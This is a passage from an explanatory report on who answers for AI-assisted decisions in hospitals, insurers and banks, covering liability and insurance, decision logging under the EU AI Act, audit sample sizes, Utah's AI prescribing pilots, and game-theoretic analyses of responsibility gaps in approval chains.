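The test of reasonable steps also ties responsibility to what the manager could control. A hospital could apply the same test to the medical director who approves the software and sets the reading times. The regime does less for victims, because a fine on a manager does not compensate them.

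### Developers that insure their own system's decisions

If no clinician approves the individual case, the developer is the obvious party to answer for the outcome. In Utah, Doctronic is testing AI-assisted prescription renewals and has obtained malpractice insurance. Anderson told Tanner that this might be a sign that technology companies are starting to accept some of the liability, particularly for systems that act with some independence. Anderson also said that Utah was considering shared liability.

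Insurance makes a company's promise to answer for errors more credible, because a patient can collect from the insurer if a young company has run out of money. An insurer may also demand evidence of safety before it sells the policy, and raise the premium after repeated claims.

Software can repeat one error far more often than a doctor can. Suppose a developer has $5 million of insurance cover for the year, and a faulty update renews a dangerous prescription for 40 patients. If each patient has a claim worth $250,000, the claims total $10 million and the policy covers half. Anyone who relies on a developer's insurance should therefore check the annual limit as well as the limit for each claim.

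Ordinary business insurance policies may not cover this gap. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies.

### A licensed professional who signs off the system

Unlike doctors and lawyers, the people who build their software usually don't hold licences. In *Statutory Professions in AI governance and their consequences for explainable AI*, NiFhaolain, Hines and Nallur (2023) propose a new regulated profession, with the working title AI Architect. Certain AI systems would legally need an AI Architect's signature.

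The architect would make sure that developers had examined their data properly and followed best practice, and would explain the model to the people it affects. An architect would work on both development and deployment, and would have to oversee any substantive change to the system or its setting. Like other professionals, architects would carry indemnity insurance, and a regulator could discipline them or strike them off.

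NiFhaolain and colleagues argue that companies exist partly to shield people from personal liability, so rules aimed only at companies leave individuals with too little at stake. They found that 69 of the 229 regulated professions listed for Ireland in a European database require indemnity insurance, and that all 69 deal with risks to health, safety or rights. AI can also threaten health, safety and rights, but its developers need no licence.

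The proposal's best feature is that it protects architects who refuse to sign. Their professional duties would take precedence over their employer's instructions, as an in-house solicitor's do, and dismissing them for carrying out those duties could be wrongful. This would make them much harder to remove than a head of AI ethics, whom a company can make redundant.

An architect may still be unable to vouch for what they sign. Many products now run on a large model from another company, and an architect at the hospital's supplier could test that model but could not examine its training data. By signing, the architect would become another person with responsibility and too little control.

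The sums may also be too large for one person's insurance. Suppose an architect approves an update that misses one bleed in every hundred that the old version would have caught. Across 100 hospitals with 500 bleeds a year each, the update would miss 500 more bleeds a year, costing £5 million at the earlier average of £10,000 each. Requiring an architect's signature could improve the decision to release a product, but the company would still have to pay for most of the harm.

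### A model clause on outcomes

A contract between a hospital and a developer cannot bind an injured patient, a court or the GMC, but it can record who will pay first, who will explain what happened and who will reimburse whom. The invented hospital could adopt these terms, putting the first three in its own policy and the others in its contract with the developer.

> The hospital will handle every patient's claim and pay any compensation it or its staff owe, without waiting to recover money from the developer. The radiologist will account for the care taken in reading a scan. If the GMC investigates, the hospital will give it a record of the time and information the radiologist had. The medical director will answer to the board for the choice of software, the time allowed for each scan and the response to the developer's warnings. The developer will reimburse the hospital for losses caused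 by defects it did not clearly disclose, by performance below its published figures and by faulty updates. A warning counts as disclosure only if the developer sent it to the medical director. The developer will carry insurance for these losses, and any cap on what it owes will be at least the insured amount. The hospital will not indemnify the developer for the developer's own errors.

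## Keeping the record and assigning the audit

The invented hospital has promised to tell the GMC how much time and information a radiologist had. It can keep that promise only if its systems recorded those facts on the night, because nobody will remember one normal-looking scan two years later. Someone independent also has to check the records regularly, since many patients with a missed bleed will never complain.

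### What to record about each decision

To reconstruct the decision about the bleed that the software missed on an image from the old scanner, an investigator needs seven kinds of information, shown here with invented entries.

| What to record | Entry for the missed bleed | What an investigator can check |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The original image, with the scanner's name, received at 02:10 | Whether the bleed was visible |
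| Model version | Version 4.2, set to flag scores of 0.50 or more | Whether an update or a new threshold caused the miss |
| Recommendation | Score of 0.41, no flag | How close the software came to flagging the scan |
| What the human saw, and when | No flag and no score on the screen; images open from 02:31 to 02:35 | Whether the radiologist had any warning, and how long they looked |
| Action | The radiologist reported the scan as normal at 02:35 | Who decided, and when |
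| Reasons | "No acute abnormality" | What the radiologist concluded at the time |
| Authority in force | Policy of 1 March: the radiologist reports every scan, with a target of four minutes | Whether the radiologist had the power and the time to decide otherwise |

The fourth row is easy to leave out. If the hospital stored the score of 0.41 but not the screen, an investigator might wrongly conclude that the radiologist had ignored a warning. A record of the screen could also decide a lawsuit in Utah. According to Nonalgorithmic, the state's draft law would presume that a clinician who acted on a wrong AI output had met the standard of care, provided the system showed nothing that could reasonably have revealed the error. Without that record, neither side could easily prove what the system showed.

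The last row matters because authority changes over time. The hospital might cut the reading target from eight minutes to four in March and restore it in June, so it should keep every old version of the policy with the dates it was in force. The Utah draft would also require hospitals to answer six questions in writing for each AI tool, including which version is running, which patients it covers, who may act on its output and when a clinician must review it.

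Records of authority are more useful if somebody compares them with what people did. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (Shariff, 2026) proposes a score, based partly on decision logs, for the gap between the authority an organisation documents and the authority people exercise. Shariff has not yet tested the method, but a hospital could begin with a simple count. Suppose its policy says that radiologists approve each draft report after viewing the images, and the logs show that they signed 300 of 1,000 drafts without opening them. In practice, the software had authority over those 300 reports.

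The hospital could keep one central copy of the manual and test results for each version of its software, instead of putting them in each patient's file, as long as every scan's record names the version. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the UK, has a similar rule for audit files. Its *AI in audit* (2025) says the file must document the AI tools the team used but need not repeat everything the firm has recorded centrally about how a tool was developed and works.

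An AI system's own explanation of a decision is a poor substitute for a record of what influenced that decision. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* that a language model's written explanation may omit the findings that led to its decision. They built an emergency-care system, Decision2Care, that gives a probability for every option at each step and produces no text. Fixed rules turn the probabilities into actions. The system logs the question, the patient information available, the probabilities and the rule.

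A reviewer can then remove a test result and run the case again. When Bao and colleagues removed two blood tests, lipase and amylase, the system's accuracy on patients with pancreatitis fell by 54 percentage points. Removing the imaging reports made no difference. They also traced each of four confident but wrong diagnoses to a single imaging report. The study used past hospital records, and the method explains only the software's part in a decision, because a radiologist who has seen the software's flag can't repeat the reading as if they hadn't.

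Detailed logs can harm the people they describe. Recorded times can protect a radiologist who had only four minutes, but a manager could also use them to rank radiologists by speed. The hospital should restrict the logs to audits and investigations, and should not let the people under review edit them. Anyone who needs to correct an entry can add a new one beside it.

### Logging under the EU's AI Act

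The AI Act requires much less than the seven items above. Under Article 12, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs should help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and help the developer and deployer monitor the system.

The Act specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. For other systems, the developer has to work out which events are relevant. A developer of head-scan software could reasonably argue that it complied without storing what appeared on the radiologist's screen.

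Developers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Developers must also keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. These duties start on the same postponed dates as the Act's other rules for high-risk systems.

Six months is too short a time for a hospital to keep its logs. Under the EU's new product liability directive, patients generally have three years to sue after they learn of the injury, the defect and who is responsible, and the right to compensation usually lasts ten years from the product's release. A hospital that deleted its logs after six months could have no evidence to show a court or use against the developer. But under data protection law, organisations may not keep personal data longer than they need it.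 A sensible compromise is to keep the seven items with the patient's medical record and delete routine technical logs sooner.

### When another company holds the evidence

The phrase "under their control" limits these duties considerably. A deployer does not have to keep a log that only its supplier holds, yet it may still have to explain the decision. Article 86 of the Act, for example, entitles people to have the deployer explain some high-risk decisions, including those based on credit scores.

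Piernot, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, argues that the organisation with the duty to explain often lacks the evidence to do it. Businesses tend to log what they send to an AI service and what comes back, but often not the model version, the prompt, the documents the system retrieved, the thresholds or any later processing of the result. Suppose a bank refuses a loan in March, its supplier replaces the model in June, and the applicant asks for an explanation in October. The bank may have a record of the system's answer but no way to find out why the system gave it.

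American hospitals are about to lose one source of this evidence. According to Nonalgorithmic, a federal rule will no longer require certified health record systems to disclose how developers built a predictive tool and how well it performs from 28 December 2026. Utah's draft would make hospitals obtain that information before they use a tool. If both take effect, a Utah hospital will have to negotiate for information that certified systems previously had to disclose.

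Before signing the contract, the hospital should negotiate for a version number with every output, notice before each update, and the ability to run an old case on the version that handled it. It should also ask for access for its auditors and for whoever investigates a patient's claim.

Customers can learn a lot about software without seeing its code. The invented hospital could have run 1,000 past scans from each of its scanners through the software before using it. That might have revealed the weakness on the old scanner even if no one had read page 60 of the manual.

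### Who can audit whom

Five kinds of auditor are available to most organisations. Each can see something the others tend to miss.

| Auditor | What they can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A peer, such as a radiologist from another hospital | Whether individual decisions were sound | Sees too few cases to notice a slow decline |
| A model validator | The software's design, accuracy and limits | May not know how staff use it |
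| Internal audit | Whether peer review and validation happen and lead to changes | Works for the organisation under review |
| An outside auditor | Any of these, under contract | The organisation under review pays and may set the scope |
| A regulator | The organisation, and sometimes the developer | Often depends on figures the organisation supplies, as with Maryland's quarterly reports from insurers |

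American banking has the longest experience with independent checks on models. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and another bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), issued guidance known as SR 11-7. It introduced many banks to "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people who can find a model's faults and get them fixed. Effective challenge depended on their incentives, competence and influence. Validators generally could not be the model's developers or users, or have a stake in whether it passed.

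SR 11-7 is no longer in force, although many descriptions of good practice still cite it. The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it on 17 April 2026, and the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) rescinds the earlier guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, still calls for effective challenge by people with appropriate expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the "organizational standing and influence to effect any change".

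The new guidance is more relaxed about how a bank organises validation, saying that its quality depends on how rigorous and effective the review is, not on the structure of the bank's risk department. This is fair to small teams, where a capable colleague may review a model better than a distant department. But a board can check whether a validator reports to the model's developer much more easily than it can judge the rigour of a review, so a hospital or law firm without experience of validation should keep the older rule of separation.

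SR 26-2 is also narrow in scope, aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A bank will not face supervisory criticism merely for departing from it, though regulators can still act against unsafe practices. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing. It therefore covers a conventional credit-scoring model but not a language model that summarises loan applications for the same lending officer. The Federal Reserve leaves banks to choose suitable controls for the excluded systems under their general risk management.

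Banks often buy models from suppliers who will not share the code or the data. Under the guidance, banks should still understand how the product works, validate it, and compare its output with real outcomes. The guidance also gives internal auditors the separate job of judging whether the validators' work is rigorous and whether the bank follows its own policies. They generally should not repeat the validation.

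An organisation can test an auditor's independence by supposing that the auditor finds the head-scan software should be switched off. An independent auditor has chosen the sample, has seen the evidence without asking the people under review for it, and will not lose pay or a contract over the finding. The finding must also go to somebody who is required to respond. If it doesn't, the auditor is independent but has no influence, and SR 26-2 rightly treats influence as part of the job.

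### What the largest UK audit firms measure

The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) examined how the six largest UK audit firms (BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC) approve and monitor automated tools, some of which use AI. None of the firms had formal monitoring to measure how the tools affected audit quality.

The firms counted how many audit teams used their more popular tools, and typically did so to manage software licences. One firm also reported usage against targets. These figures do not show whether a tool helps auditors find errors, and a usage target could encourage teams to apply a tool where it does not fit.

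The firms checked tools more thoroughly before approval than after it. All six tested whether a tool worked as intended and gave reliable output before approving it, though some had no formal written policy and only two recorded the tool's limitations on the approval form. Most approved a tool again only when it changed, and generally relied on the person in charge of the tool to notice the change. Two firms required that person to confirm every year that nothing significant had changed, and one required a fresh approval at least every three years.

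The review describes the firms' answers from the second quarter of 2024, when the firms were already planning improvements. It does not show that the tools made audits worse. The tools' effect is hard to measure because a failed audit may come to light only years later, and because firms may use more tools on their largest and most complicated clients. A firm could still have an auditor hand-test a random sample of transactions that its software rated low-risk, which would at least show how often the software missed something.

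The FRC has since published guidance on generative and agentic AI. According to ACCA's *FRC guidance on AI tools in audit engagements*, firms have to judge how much checking each tool needs, and the guidance does not change who is accountable for audit quality.

### How much a clean sample proves

When an auditor finds no errors in a sample, how confidently they can report that all is well depends on the size of the sample.

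Suppose the true error rate is *p*, and the auditor checks *n* cases at random. The chance that all of them are clean is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the error rate at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

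*p* ≈ 3/*n*

When a sample contains no errors, statisticians use the rule of three, which puts the 95 per cent upper limit on the error rate at about three divided by the sample size. Finding no errors in a sample of 300 cases is therefore good evidence that the error rate is below 1 per cent, but not that it is below 0.1 per cent.

In the invented hospital, 25 of the 8,575 unflagged scans show a bleed, or 0.29 per cent. The table applies the rule to samples of those scans and gives reading times at 8 minutes 25 seconds a scan.

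| Unflagged scans in the sample | Upper bound if the auditor finds no bleed | Chance that the sample contains no bleed | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 75% | 14 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 42% | 42 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 5% | 140 hours |

A sample of 300 would contain none of the missed bleeds about 42 per cent of the time. The auditor could then say only that there were probably fewer than 86 missed bleeds in the year, more than three times the true number.

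Small samples are even worse for detecting change. Suppose an update doubles missed bleeds from 25 to 50. A sample of 300 scans would still contain none of them 17 per cent of the time. If nothing had changed, the same sample would contain two or more 22 per cent of the time, which might look like a decline in performance.

The rule also assumes that auditors catch every bleed in the sample. If they catch 90 per cent, the bound for 300 clean scans rises from 1 to 1.1 per cent, and if they catch only 40 per cent, it rises to 2.5 per cent. Auditors should therefore take more time over the scans than the original radiologist had, and read them without seeing the first report.

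The hospital can find more errors with the same effort by sampling more heavily where errors are more likely. In the earlier example, 2,000 of the unflagged scans came from patients on blood thinners or with recent head injuries, and these included 15 of the 25 missed bleeds. If the auditor reads 300 scans from this group and 300 from the rest, the chance of finding no bleed is about 7 per cent, compared with about 17 per cent for 600 scans chosen at random from the whole set. The auditor should still sample the lower-risk group, because the hospital may be wrong about which patients are at risk.

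### Nolla's first 100 patients

Utah's pilot with Nolla Health uses staged reviews of this kind to decide how much freedom an AI should get. Since October 2026, Nolla's system has issued first prescriptions for acne to adults, choosing from a fixed set of skin treatments. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review prescriptions after they are issued for the next 400, and then check a weekly sample.

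If the physicians find nothing wrong in the first 100 cases, the rule of three shows only that the error rate is probably below about 3 per cent. That would still allow up to 300 wrong prescriptions among 10,000 patients. If they find nothing wrong in the first 500 cases, the upper bound falls to 0.6 per cent, or 60 in 10,000.

In the final stage, each week's checks give much less information. If physicians check 20 prescriptions in a week and find no errors, they can rule out only an error rate above about 14 per cent for that week. (The rule of three, which is less exact for small samples, gives 15 per cent.) Fifty such weeks would give 1,000 cases and a bound of 0.3 per cent, but only if the system stayed the same throughout. The count should restart after an update, which is another reason to record the version with every prescription.

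Accounts of the pilot differ on how physicians review the prescriptions. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), citing the company, reports that two physicians independently approve each of the first 100 prescriptions. In the final stage, a physician checks 10 per cent of prescriptions each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes one physician in the first stage and a weekly sample in the last. A percentage is better if the service grows, because the sample grows with it.

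ABC News reports that Nolla must reach 95 per cent agreement with physicians, have no serious adverse events and obtain the state's written approval before it can move to the next stage. Five disagreements in 100 cases would meet the agreement threshold, but would be compatible with a true disagreement rate of about 10 per cent. That threshold may be acceptable for acne creams, where many disagreements will be over two reasonable treatments, but it would be alarming for blood thinners.

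Nolla's evidence also includes tests done before the first 100 patients. Its chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, said in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases and that the first stage was a chance to "do it live". A hundred live cases are enough to reveal common problems, such as photographs the system can't read, but too few to reveal rare ones.

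The pilot's greater weakness as an audit is its lack of independence. Fadul is on the team of physicians overseeing the pilot, according to ASCO AI in Oncology, so someone with a role in the company helps judge its product. The company also writes the monthly reports that the state receives. Zach Boyd, who runs Utah's AI policy office, told KSL that these reports cover things like the number of patients and any outcomes the company has observed.

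Utah already faced this problem in Doctronic's pilot of AI prescription renewals. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the system generally agreed with physicians in its first five months, but that the results came from a small sample and Doctronic's own physicians. The state has begun an independent review. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), some of Utah's experts wanted more caution, and 11 of the 14 members of its medical licensing board signed a letter of concern in April.

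Doctronic's larger samples are also less informative when divided by drug. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* says that physicians will review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. If they found no errors in all 1,250 cases, the overall error rate would probably be below 0.24 per cent. But the pilot covers 192 drugs, so if each patient renewed one drug, there would be an average of six or seven patients per drug. Six renewals without an error cannot rule out an error rate of a third for that drug. The state should therefore ask for results by type of drug, and for more cases involving dangerous drugs.

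### Why overriding can hide whether the AI was right

Even an otherwise perfect log is incomplete if nobody finds out what happened after an override. Francis de Véricourt and Huseyin Gurkan analyse this problem in *Is Your Machine Better Than You? You May Never Know* (2023). In their model, a doctor supervises a machine that repeatedly recommends whether to perform a procedure such as a biopsy. The doctor tries to learn from experience whether the machine's judgement is better than their own.

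The doctor learns the truth only after acting. For example, a biopsy shows whether the patient had cancer, but if the machine recommends one and the doctor refuses, nobody finds out who was right, and the doctor learns nothing about the machine from that case. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that under some conditions the doctor never reaches a conclusion about the machine and keeps overruling it from time to time indefinitely. Under other conditions, the doctor may come to believe that the machine is better when it is not.

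The same selection would distort the invented hospital's figures. Radiologists accepted 525 flags, and 455 of those patients were bleeding. If the hospital followed up only accepted flags, it would not count the 20 bleeds among the 900 dismissed flags, and the software would appear to be right 87 per cent of the time, when only 33 per cent of all its flags were correct.

Whichever judgement prevails, the hospital should store both the software's output and the radiologist's own reading, ideally made before the radiologist sees that output. An auditor can then pick out the disagreements and check which judgement was right, using a second reading, a later scan or a search for patients who returned with a bleed, for example. A sample of 150 of the 900 dismissed flags would take about 21 hours to read and would have about a 97 per cent chance of including at least one missed bleed.

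Two recorded opinions alone do not show which was right, and in some professions this is harder to find out. A lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. It could approve a small random sample of the applicants it would normally reject, and accept some losses to get the information. A judge cannot ethically release dangerous defendants at random to test an algorithm, so an auditor has to rely on statistical estimates, as the bail study did.

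### Assigning the hospital's audit

The invented hospital could have a radiologist read 600 unflagged scans and 150 dismissed flags a year. At £100 an hour, this would cost about £10,500. The radiologist should come from another hospital and choose the scans from the complete log, so that nobody in the department can influence which ones are audited.

A clinical safety officer would track the results by software version and by scanner, since an overall average could hide a fault that affects only the old scanner. Internal audit would check once a year that both had done this work and that somebody had acted on what they found.

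The audit findings should go to the board as well as to the medical director. The director chose the software and set the reading times, so if only the director receives the findings, the director controls the explanation of any problems with those decisions.

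## Testing an approval chain for gaps and overlaps

An audit finds faults in an approval chain only once the chain is in use. An organisation can find some of them earlier by tracing, on paper, every path a case could take and asking who could change the result. This is most useful when software and several people handle the same case in turn, as when a health insurer decides whether to pay for a treatment.

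### What a responsibility matrix misses

Organisations often plan such work with a RACI matrix, a table with a row for each task and a column for each role. According to NHS Education for Scotland's *RACI matrix*, people who are Responsible (R) do the work, and whoever is Accountable (A) has final ownership or approval. People who are Consulted (C) give advice beforehand, and people who are Informed (I) hear about progress and results. Each task should have at least one R and normally only one A.

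An insurer might fill in the matrix like this.

| Task | Software | Physician | Senior doctor | Patient's doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend approval or denial | R | I | A | C |
| Decide the claim | C | R | A | C |
| Notify the patient | R | I | A | I |

This matrix passes both checks, and discussing how to fill it in may expose some misunderstandings. But it has no letter for an override right or for audit responsibility. It also assigns only forward-looking responsibility, the duty to perform a task. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) separates this from backward-looking responsibility, which concerns who caused a failure and who should bear the consequences. A RACI matrix leaves backward-looking responsibility to be worked out after something has gone wrong.

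The matrix also doesn't show what happens on each path. Suppose the software recommends denial and the physician disagrees. The senior doctor might be a supervisor whose consent the physician needs, or a director who can take over any claim but rarely does. The matrix looks the same in both cases, but the two rules have quite different faults. Cabanillas, Resinas and Ruiz-Cortés ran into this problem in *Mixing RASCI Matrices and BPMN Together for Responsibility Management* when they converted matrices into flow charts. They could add an approval step for the accountable person, but found no general rule for what should happen if that person refuses.

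### Drawing the chain as a tree

The computer scientists Pavel Naumov and Jia Tao use a method that follows each path through the process. They draw the process as a decision tree, which starts at a single point and branches whenever a party acts. A party can be a person or software. Every path ends in an outcome, which for the insurer is approval or denial.

A strategy is a party's plan for what to do at each of its own points. A party can guarantee an outcome from a given point if it has a strategy that leads there whatever the others do. To find out who can guarantee what, start at the ends of the tree and work backwards:

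- At a party's own point, it can guarantee an outcome if at least one branch leads to that outcome or to a point from which the party can guarantee it.
- At somebody else's point, it can guarantee the outcome only if every branch does so.

As in the earlier surgery example, a party is responsible for an outcome if, at some point on the path, it could have guaranteed a different one. Naumov and Tao call this counterfactual responsibility. A path with no responsible party has a gap, and a path with several has diffusion. A party is a "dictator" at a point if it can guarantee any of the possible outcomes from there, which here means it can settle this claim either way.

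### The two theorems

In *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) prove that a tree has no gaps exactly when every path passes through a point where somebody is a dictator. They call this an elected dictatorship, because earlier steps can determine who gets the final say. The theorem assumes two possible outcomes and that everyone knows what has already happened, but it allows several parties to act at once.

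Half of the proof is that anyone who could have settled the claim either way could have guaranteed the opposite of whatever happened, and is therefore responsible.

For the other half, suppose a tree has no gaps but one of its paths has no dictator. Somebody is responsible for that path's outcome, so at some point they could guarantee, say, an approval. They could not also guarantee a denial there, because that would make them a dictator. From that point, the claim could still reach approval by a route on which this person can always guarantee approval and never denial. Nobody else can guarantee a denial on that route either, because this person can guarantee approval. Anyone responsible for the approval must therefore have been able to guarantee a denial at an earlier point. The same argument then requires another person at a still earlier point, and so on until the tree has no earlier points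 left. A tree without gaps must therefore have a dictator on every path.

In *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) prove the companion result on overlaps, that a tree without diffusion must also be an elected dictatorship. The theorem allows more than two outcomes but requires a finite tree, full information and parties that act one at a time. With only two parties, one must be a dictator from the start.

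The converse is false, since an elected dictatorship can still have diffusion. The US Congress, treated as a single party, is a dictator from the start because it can kill a bill by rejecting it or make it law, overriding the president's veto if necessary. But if the president vetoes a bill and Congress fails to override the veto, either could have made the bill law, and both are responsible for its failure.

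Together, the theorems show that when a chain has two outcomes and fully informed parties take turns, it has no gaps if it has no diffusion. A designer who finds a gap in such a chain should therefore expect to find diffusion on another path.

This rule works only when people decide in turn. If three physicians decide appeals by secret majority vote, no member can guarantee an outcome alone, so there is no diffusion, but every outcome is a gap.

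### A physician decides every claim

In the simplest chain, the software recommends approval or denial and a physician then decides. Whatever the software recommends, the physician can still approve or deny, so the physician, not the software, is responsible for the outcome in all four combinations of recommendation and decision.

If the physician and the software are the only two parties, the insurer cannot give the software a little power and still have exactly one responsible party on every path. If the physician can settle every claim and the software can also guarantee some result that is still in doubt, both will be responsible on at least one path.

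### Software approves alone but refers possible denials

Suppose the software may approve a claim immediately but must refer any possible denial to a physician, as some state laws on AI in health insurance appear to allow.

| Path | Who could have guaranteed the opposite | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The software approves | Nobody | Gap |
| The software refers, and the physician approves | The physician | One responsible party |
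| The software refers, and the physician denies | The software and the physician | Diffusion |

Suppose the software approves a back operation the patient did not need, and the surgery injures them. The physician never saw the claim. The software could have referred it to the physician, but the physician might have approved it, so the software could not have guaranteed a denial.

When the physician denies a claim, the software shares responsibility because it could have approved the claim at once. But software cannot pay damages or appear before a licensing board. Jiang and Naumov suggest that, for now, responsibility for what artificial agents do should probably pass to their owners and manufacturers. The insurer should therefore write, beside each of the software's branches, the name of the company or person who answers for it.

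Jiang and Naumov also test only outcomes that break a rule. If the insurer cares only about wrongful denials, automatic approvals are not tested and the gap disappears. That may suit a law meant to protect patients from refusals, but an insurer that pays for unnecessary surgery should test approvals too.

The insurer can also extend the tree upwards to include the manager who switched on automatic approval. If the manager had left it off, a physician would have decided the claim and might still have approved it. The manager is therefore not responsible for the approval, but could have guaranteed that somebody would be. Shi (2023), in *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games*, calls this higher-order responsibility and observes that managers who assign tasks are often responsible for the lack of a responsible person.

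Shi's example is Barry Beach, a prisoner in Montana whom the governor could free only with a state board's support. In December 2014 legislators introduced a bill to let the governor act alone. If they had rejected it and the board had then refused clemency, nobody would have been responsible for keeping Beach in prison, but the legislature and the board would each have been responsible for that gap in responsibility. The state House approved the bill, and the governor granted clemency in November 2015.

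Shi proves that in any finite tree somebody is responsible at some level. If nobody is responsible for the outcome, somebody is responsible for that gap, or for the fact that nobody is responsible for the gap, and so on.

### A physician needs consent to disagree

An insurer worried about inconsistent decisions might require physicians to get a supervisor's consent before going against the software's recommendation. The table shows what can happen after the software recommends a denial.

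| What the doctors do | Outcome | Who could have guaranteed the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| The physician goes along | Denial | Nobody |
| The physician asks to approve, and the supervisor refuses | Denial | The supervisor |
| The physician asks to approve, and the supervisor consents | Approval | The physician and the supervisor |

A physician who goes along with the denial could have asked the supervisor for consent, but the supervisor might have refused. The supervisor could not have acted without a request. The software could not have guaranteed an approval either, because the two doctors could have turned a favourable recommendation into a denial. The same pattern holds when the software recommends approval, with the outcomes reversed.

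The physician therefore becomes responsible for an outcome only by disagreeing with the software and getting consent. This discourages disagreement, even though the physician's job is to catch the software's mistakes.

Changing the order does not remove the gap. If the supervisor decides beforehand whether the physician may depart from the recommendation, the gap moves to the path where the supervisor says no.

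Having people decide in turn can close other gaps. In an example from Jiang and Naumov, a dance team must send a woman and a man in matching colours to an opening ceremony. Ann, Bob and Charles each choose red, white or blue without consulting the others, and they all choose different colours. None of them could have guaranteed a match, so no one is responsible. If Ann chooses first and the men follow in turn, both men are responsible for a failure because either could have matched her. If Ann chooses last, she alone is responsible because she can match one of the men without anyone's consent.

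The insurer could give its physicians the same power by letting them depart from the recommendation at once and tell the supervisor afterwards, instead of getting consent first. Each path would again have one responsible party. If the insurer wants a senior decision on every recommended denial, the supervisor should decide all of them, including those where the physician agrees with the software. That would close the gap but take more of the supervisor's time.

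### A director may take over any claim

Suppose instead that a director sees each claim first and either takes it over or leaves it to the physician. This chain has no gaps, because the director can always settle the claim either way. The director alone is responsible for a claim the director takes over, but both are responsible for whatever the physician decides on a claim the director leaves.

A director who delegates a decision remains responsible for it. Naumov and Tao describe a dean who can make an unpopular decision or hand it to a three-member committee that votes by secret ballot. In every case, the dean is responsible for the outcome and no committee member is individually responsible.

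The order of decisions affects who is responsible. If the director may reverse the physician's decision afterwards, the physician can no longer guarantee any outcome. The director is then the only responsible party, even for a claim the physician decided carelessly.

At high volume, this control has little practical effect. Suppose the insurer's physicians decide 400 claims a day, and the director has one hour for takeovers at 12 minutes each. The director can take over only five claims, but is responsible for all 400 under the tree, because it is applied to each claim separately and the director could have taken over any one of them. If the physicians get eight claims a day wrong and the director picks five at random, the director will catch about one error every ten days.

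*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes the same limit for AI agents and recommends that humans decide at defined points, chosen by the action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. The insurer could send the five or so most dangerous claims each day to the director and the rest to a physician, with the director having no right to take over the physician's claims.

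A fixed rule should determine which claims go to the director. If a physician chose which claims to refer, the physician could have settled them instead and would share responsibility for the director's decisions. Software can also sort claims without becoming responsible, provided it chooses only which doctor decides and that doctor is free to decide either way.

### When people do not know enough

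Both theorems assume full information. Naumov and Tao show what changes without it using a game in which Alice holds a long straw and a short one, and Bob picks without knowing which is which. If he loses, he counts as responsible under the definition used so far, because the other straw would have won. They reject this result and add the condition that a responsible party must have known how to bring about the other outcome.

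For the insurer, this matters when the outcomes are "right decision" and "wrong decision" rather than approval and denial. Suppose the software's summary sometimes omits a test result that would justify the treatment, and a physician who sees only the summary cannot tell when it has. One of the physician's choices is always correct, but the physician does not know which. Even the simplest chain, in which a physician decides every claim, then has a gap.

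The gap closes if the physician can open the full record and the insurer allows enough time to read it, because the physician then knows a way to reach the right decision.

With imperfect information, a chain with two outcomes still has no gaps if every path passes a point where one party knows how to bring about either outcome. Some chains without gaps don't meet this condition, but they must still have, on every path, somebody who knows how to bring about one outcome and has some way, perhaps without knowing it, to bring about the other. Designers should aim for the first condition, because a chain can meet the second and still have gaps.

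### What this definition of responsibility leaves out

The test is demanding because it picks out only those who could have guaranteed a different outcome. Many people would blame the physician who went along with a bad denial without even asking the supervisor.

An earlier definition, in *Voids or Fragmentation* (Braham and van Hees, 2018), makes people responsible for an outcome if they acted autonomously, contributed causally to it, and had an alternative that would have made such a contribution less likely. The physician's agreement helped produce the denial, and asking for consent would have reduced the chance of contributing to it. On this definition, the physician is responsible and the path has no gap.

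Braham and van Hees have their own impossibility result for decisions with at least three possible outcomes. An arrangement that never produces a gap, and never makes people responsible for different features of the same outcome, must have a dictator. They call this splitting of responsibility fragmentation. In their example, a hiring committee's vote is a three-way tie between Alice and Ben, both social choice theorists, and Charlie, an econometrician. The chair breaks the tie for Ben. The member who voted for Alice is responsible for the department hiring a theorist but not for it hiring a man, and the reverse is true of the member who voted for Charlie.

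Braham and van Hees would rather accept fragmentation than gaps or dictators. Gaps can let culpable managers escape responsibility, and a dictator makes less use of what other people know. Fragmentation makes it harder to compare how much each person owes, but it often reflects real differences between their jobs. The invented hospital accepts some fragmentation by having the radiologist answer for the care taken over a scan and the medical director for the time allowed.

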